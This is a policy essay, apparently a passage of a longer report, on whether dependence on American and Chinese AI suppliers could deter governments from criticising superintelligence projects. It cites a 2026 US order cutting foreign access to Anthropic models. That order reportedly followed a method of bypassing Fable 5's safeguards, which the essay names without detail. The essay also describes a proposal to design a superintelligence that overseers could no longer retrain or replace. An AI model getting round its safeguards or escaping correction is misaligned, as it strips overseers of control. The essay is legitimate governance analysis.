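| Measure | American share | Chinese share |
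|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| World spending on cloud services, second quarter of 2026 | 67% (Amazon, Microsoft and Google only) | – |
| Data centre projects outside the US, by value, to 2024 | 48% | 5% |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 41% | 48% |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 33% | About 66% |

OpenRouter passes requests from programmers' software to many companies' models. The service attracts people who compare prices, and its data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so the last row probably overstates China's share of total use.

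Competition in the cloud market does little to reduce dependence on the United States, because a ministry that moves from Amazon to Google still has an American supplier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points of market share in the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon lost three.

### Which models people use

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Norway, whose prime minister helped launch the September call for control of frontier AI, had one of the highest rates at 48.6 per cent. Most TPNW parties are in the South, so a cut-off today would on average hurt them less than Norway. But they hope to use much more AI later, which is why participants at the Bridgetown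 summit asked for shared chips.

Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American open models in the summer of 2025 and that the gap has since widened. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads on the largest sharing platform, according to Hugging Face (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times.

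The best evidence from poorer countries concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa use it at two to four times the rate elsewhere, and that its market share was 49 per cent in Cuba, a party to the TPNW. Microsoft attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot, promotion by the telecoms company Huawei, and restrictions on American services in some countries. These are rough estimates from a competitor, based on data from its own products. Many of these people probably use the chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's servers, rather than a downloaded copy of the model. If so, they could lose access as easily as ChatGPT users could.

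Government use is harder to measure because ministries often buy AI inside larger software contracts. Suppliers do want government customers. OpenAI, for example, has a division called OpenAI for Countries, and in 2025 the company agreed with Estonia to bring ChatGPT into secondary schools and with Britain to look for uses in public services. If a government relied on these services, a cut-off would disrupt its own work as well as private companies.

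### How a supplier could punish a critic

The United States has most of the means of pressure and has recently used or prepared several of them. None of the examples below was a response to criticism of superintelligence.

| Pressure | How it would work | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Washington orders a company to stop serving foreigners | The order of June 2026 |
| Cyber defence | American organizations get the newest model first | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
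| Chip licences | Washington caps or refuses exports of AI chips | The chip rule of January 2025 |
| Trade | The supplier's government raises tariffs | The 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025 |
| Visas | Critics cannot enter the United States | The ban on Thierry Breton in December 2025 |
| Investment | A company cancels a planned data centre | No clear case |

The chip rule, one of the Biden administration's last, would have let 18 partners buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Ireland and New Zealand, both TPNW members, were among the 18, so Washington was evidently not using the rule to punish the treaty's members. Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, which are also members, were in the capped group.

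The Brazil and Breton cases were closer to punishment for policy. When Trump announced the tariff, he complained about the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Breton, a former European commissioner, had championed the EU's rules for online platforms. China has used trade in the same way, for instance by blocking Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there in 2021.

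Such pressure does not always work. Lula's government faced the tariff in 2025, and in September 2026 he criticized AI companies more harshly than any other leader quoted from the General Assembly debate. But Brazil is large and has many other customers, and a smaller country might have kept quiet.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

The clearest cases of lost access both involve Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave access only to selected partners, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* lists the launch partners, which were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

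No EU government had access to Anthropic's Mythos model when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss it. Germany's central bank wanted Europe to ask Anthropic or the US government for access, because without the model banks could not find the flaws they needed to test their systems against. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said all relevant institutions should have the technology. Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organizations access, but the White House objected that the company lacked the computing power to serve them without reducing the government's own access. By 1 June, Anthropic was preparing to give the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body to receive it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

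A much broader restriction followed on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States, even the company's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the two models off for everyone, though older models kept working. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that customers who used the new models through large cloud platforms also lost access, whichever platform they used, because the order bound the company that supplied the models.

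American organizations regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)). The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. By then, foreign customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

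The order had nothing to do with foreign criticism. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Americans lost access as well. The case shows that Washington can cut off the whole world in an evening, but it is little evidence of whether Washington would do so to silence a critic. Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that the news "sent shockwaves through tech" in Canada. Governments that remember the cutoff may hold back criticism even if no one threatens them.

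### Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico

The three states that lead on autonomous weapons rely on the United States and China to very different degrees. If dependence silences critics, it should have affected these states.

| State | Ties with the United States | Ties with China | November 2026 proposal to negotiate on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Trade terms set through the EU; not in NATO | Trade terms set through the EU | Joined |
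| Costa Rica | Largest export market; free trade agreement | Free trade agreement since 2011; Huawei kept out of the 5G network | Did not join |
| Mexico | Buys more than four-fifths of Mexico's exports | Major source of imports, many under new Mexican tariffs since January 2026 | Joined |

Mexico has the most to fear from Washington, and it earns money from the AI race because its factories assemble many of the servers that go into American data centres. Yet after the June cut-off, Mexico co-hosted the September forum that called for a treaty and joined the November proposal. Austria did the same at less risk, because Washington cannot easily start a trade dispute with it without involving the rest of the EU.

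Costa Rica's absence from the November proposal is harder to interpret, because the country has felt American pressure directly. In 2025 the United States revoked the visas of several Costa Rican legislators who had opposed their government's exclusion of Huawei, and of Óscar Arias, a former president and Nobel peace laureate. But that dispute was about Chinese telecoms equipment, and Costa Rica's government already agreed with the United States. The absence could equally reflect a change of priorities under the new president, who took office in May 2026. Costa Rican diplomatic records would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

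Dependence probably does not explain why all three were missing from the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call, since Germany, Canada and Norway signed it and depend at least as heavily on American protection and technology. Microsoft estimates that 31.4 per cent of working-age people in Austria and 26.5 per cent in Costa Rica used AI in late 2025, compared with 46.4 per cent in Norway.

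Weaker states have persisted in seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, but this is only limited evidence that they would do the same on superintelligence. Such a treaty would restrict armies, not commercial models, so OpenAI and Alibaba would have little reason to retaliate.

### How AI dependence differs from a nuclear umbrella

States that depend on American AI are in a similar position to the umbrella states, which have all stayed out of the TPNW. Washington could use AI access as leverage, much as it reportedly used military cooperation when Sweden was considering the nuclear ban. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that, in return for continued access, Washington may ask states to limit technology cooperation with China, make security commitments or change what they buy. It could also ask them to stay out of a treaty against superintelligence.

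A state under a nuclear umbrella cannot join the TPNW and keep that protection, but a treaty against superintelligence could let parties go on using existing models, provided its assistance clause did not cover subscriptions. They would then lose access only if the supplier retaliated, which would cost the supplier money. Anthropic obeyed the June order but publicly disagreed with it, apologized to customers and worked to get it lifted. No comparable company lobbied for American allies when Washington warned them about the nuclear ban.

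In other ways, dependence on AI providers is worse than dependence on nuclear protection. The 155 states outside nuclear alliances could write the TPNW without a protector's permission, but hardly any state is outside the AI market, so a new campaign would have no large group of independent states to start from. Alliance treaties commit the United States to defend its allies, but no treaty guarantees any country access to AI models. The United States could also block one country's AI access for a week and then restore it, whereas it would be hard to withdraw nuclear protection from one NATO member without alarming the others.

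More states therefore depend on foreign AI than on nuclear protection, but each probably depends on it less. This dependence seems more likely to make governments soften their criticism than to stop them from taking part. The Finnish-Norwegian call fits this pattern because it contained no accusations. Its signatories may also have been polite because they want the technology, even if nobody threatened to withhold it.

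### Downloadable models and rival suppliers

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) points out that nobody can withdraw, block or remotely alter a model that a user already runs on local machines. A university running a downloaded Qwen model would have noticed no change on 12 June. A government that kept local copies of several models could criticize Washington or Beijing with less fear for its basic services.

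This protects only what the country already has. The best open models come from China and are some months behind the strongest American ones. Chinese companies could also stop publishing new versions. Running a large model takes advanced chips, and the United States can refuse to license their export. The protection is weakest in cyber defence, because an old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one can find.

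Having two supplier countries should give buyers some bargaining power, and American companies also compete with each other for foreign customers. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads OpenAI for Countries, wrote to the European Commission, according to Payment Expert (2026). But China could not replace American services for everyone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

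Playing American and Chinese providers against each other would also make it harder to treat both countries' projects alike, which a stigma campaign depends on. A country that turned to Chinese models so that it could criticize American projects would have a new reason not to criticize Chinese ones.

Some middle powers have something to withhold in return, above all the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, with their chip industries. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A large market is a less certain source of power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether European AI rules will spread abroad, as the EU's privacy rules did. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the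 extra documents only for Europe. The other replies that safety measures change the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

### Forethought's plan: bargain for access

An essay from Forethought, a research organization, describes how middle powers could use this leverage. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first and that the United States could then dominate the world economy. It argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should help and demand access to frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

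In the first of the plan's two stages, middle powers keep as much economic and military power as possible. They host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, invest in the AI companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. They also need a believable alternative, and the only one available is China. If the United States refused access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. At a later stage they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

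In the second stage, they would insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The essay acknowledges that, to make this binding, the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one, and that outsiders would struggle to verify that it had.

The essay does not resolve a weakness in using the first stage to get access. Heavy use makes a cut-off more expensive for the company but also more painful for the user, and a government under pressure may give in before the company does. Selling chips to China would be an enormous break with the United States for countries that rely on American troops.

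The plan also conflicts with stigmatization. Forethought advises middle powers to support American foreign policy so that Washington wants to keep them strong, which is hard to do while condemning the project Washington values most. The strategies overlap only in that Forethought would have middle powers demand a pause if they saw the United States heading for total dominance. Forethought expects that Washington might refuse, and warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait.

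### National rules and sovereign AI

If dependence were already silencing governments, they might avoid regulating the companies at all. Schwab and colleagues tested something close to this by mapping the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had rules on at least three of these four, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required a developer to have its model evaluated.

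The prohibitions, which are the part most relevant to a ban, restrict what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Most of these states can therefore punish someone for misusing a model but have no rule against building one that is too capable. If they joined a treaty banning superintelligence, they would be condemning other countries for something that few of them have prohibited themselves.

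Dependence is one possible reason for these gaps, but the study does not test it against others. Lawmakers may have found it easier to extend existing consumer and banking rules, and four-fifths of the bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Kenya and Nigeria, neither of which is rich or has much computing power, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to forbid.

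A more ambitious remedy is "sovereign AI", meaning computing power and models under a country's own control. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop both. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* advises each country to consider sovereign AI so that its scientists do not lose their tools when a foreign company or government changes its policy. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both companies train their models with less computing power than frontier models require.

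Leicht opposes making sovereignty the goal. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, pursuing sovereignty is a badly judged reflex that leaves middle powers on the periphery, where they suffer AI's disruption and get few of its gains. Forethought also advises middle powers against building frontier models, because catching up with the United States would be very hard.

The objection applies most strongly to full independence. A state that wants to be free to criticize could spend far less by keeping enough local chips and downloaded models to run its tax offices, hospitals and schools for a few weeks without foreign services. This backup would not have given European banks Mythos Preview, but it would have replaced most of what an ordinary ministry stood to lose in June.
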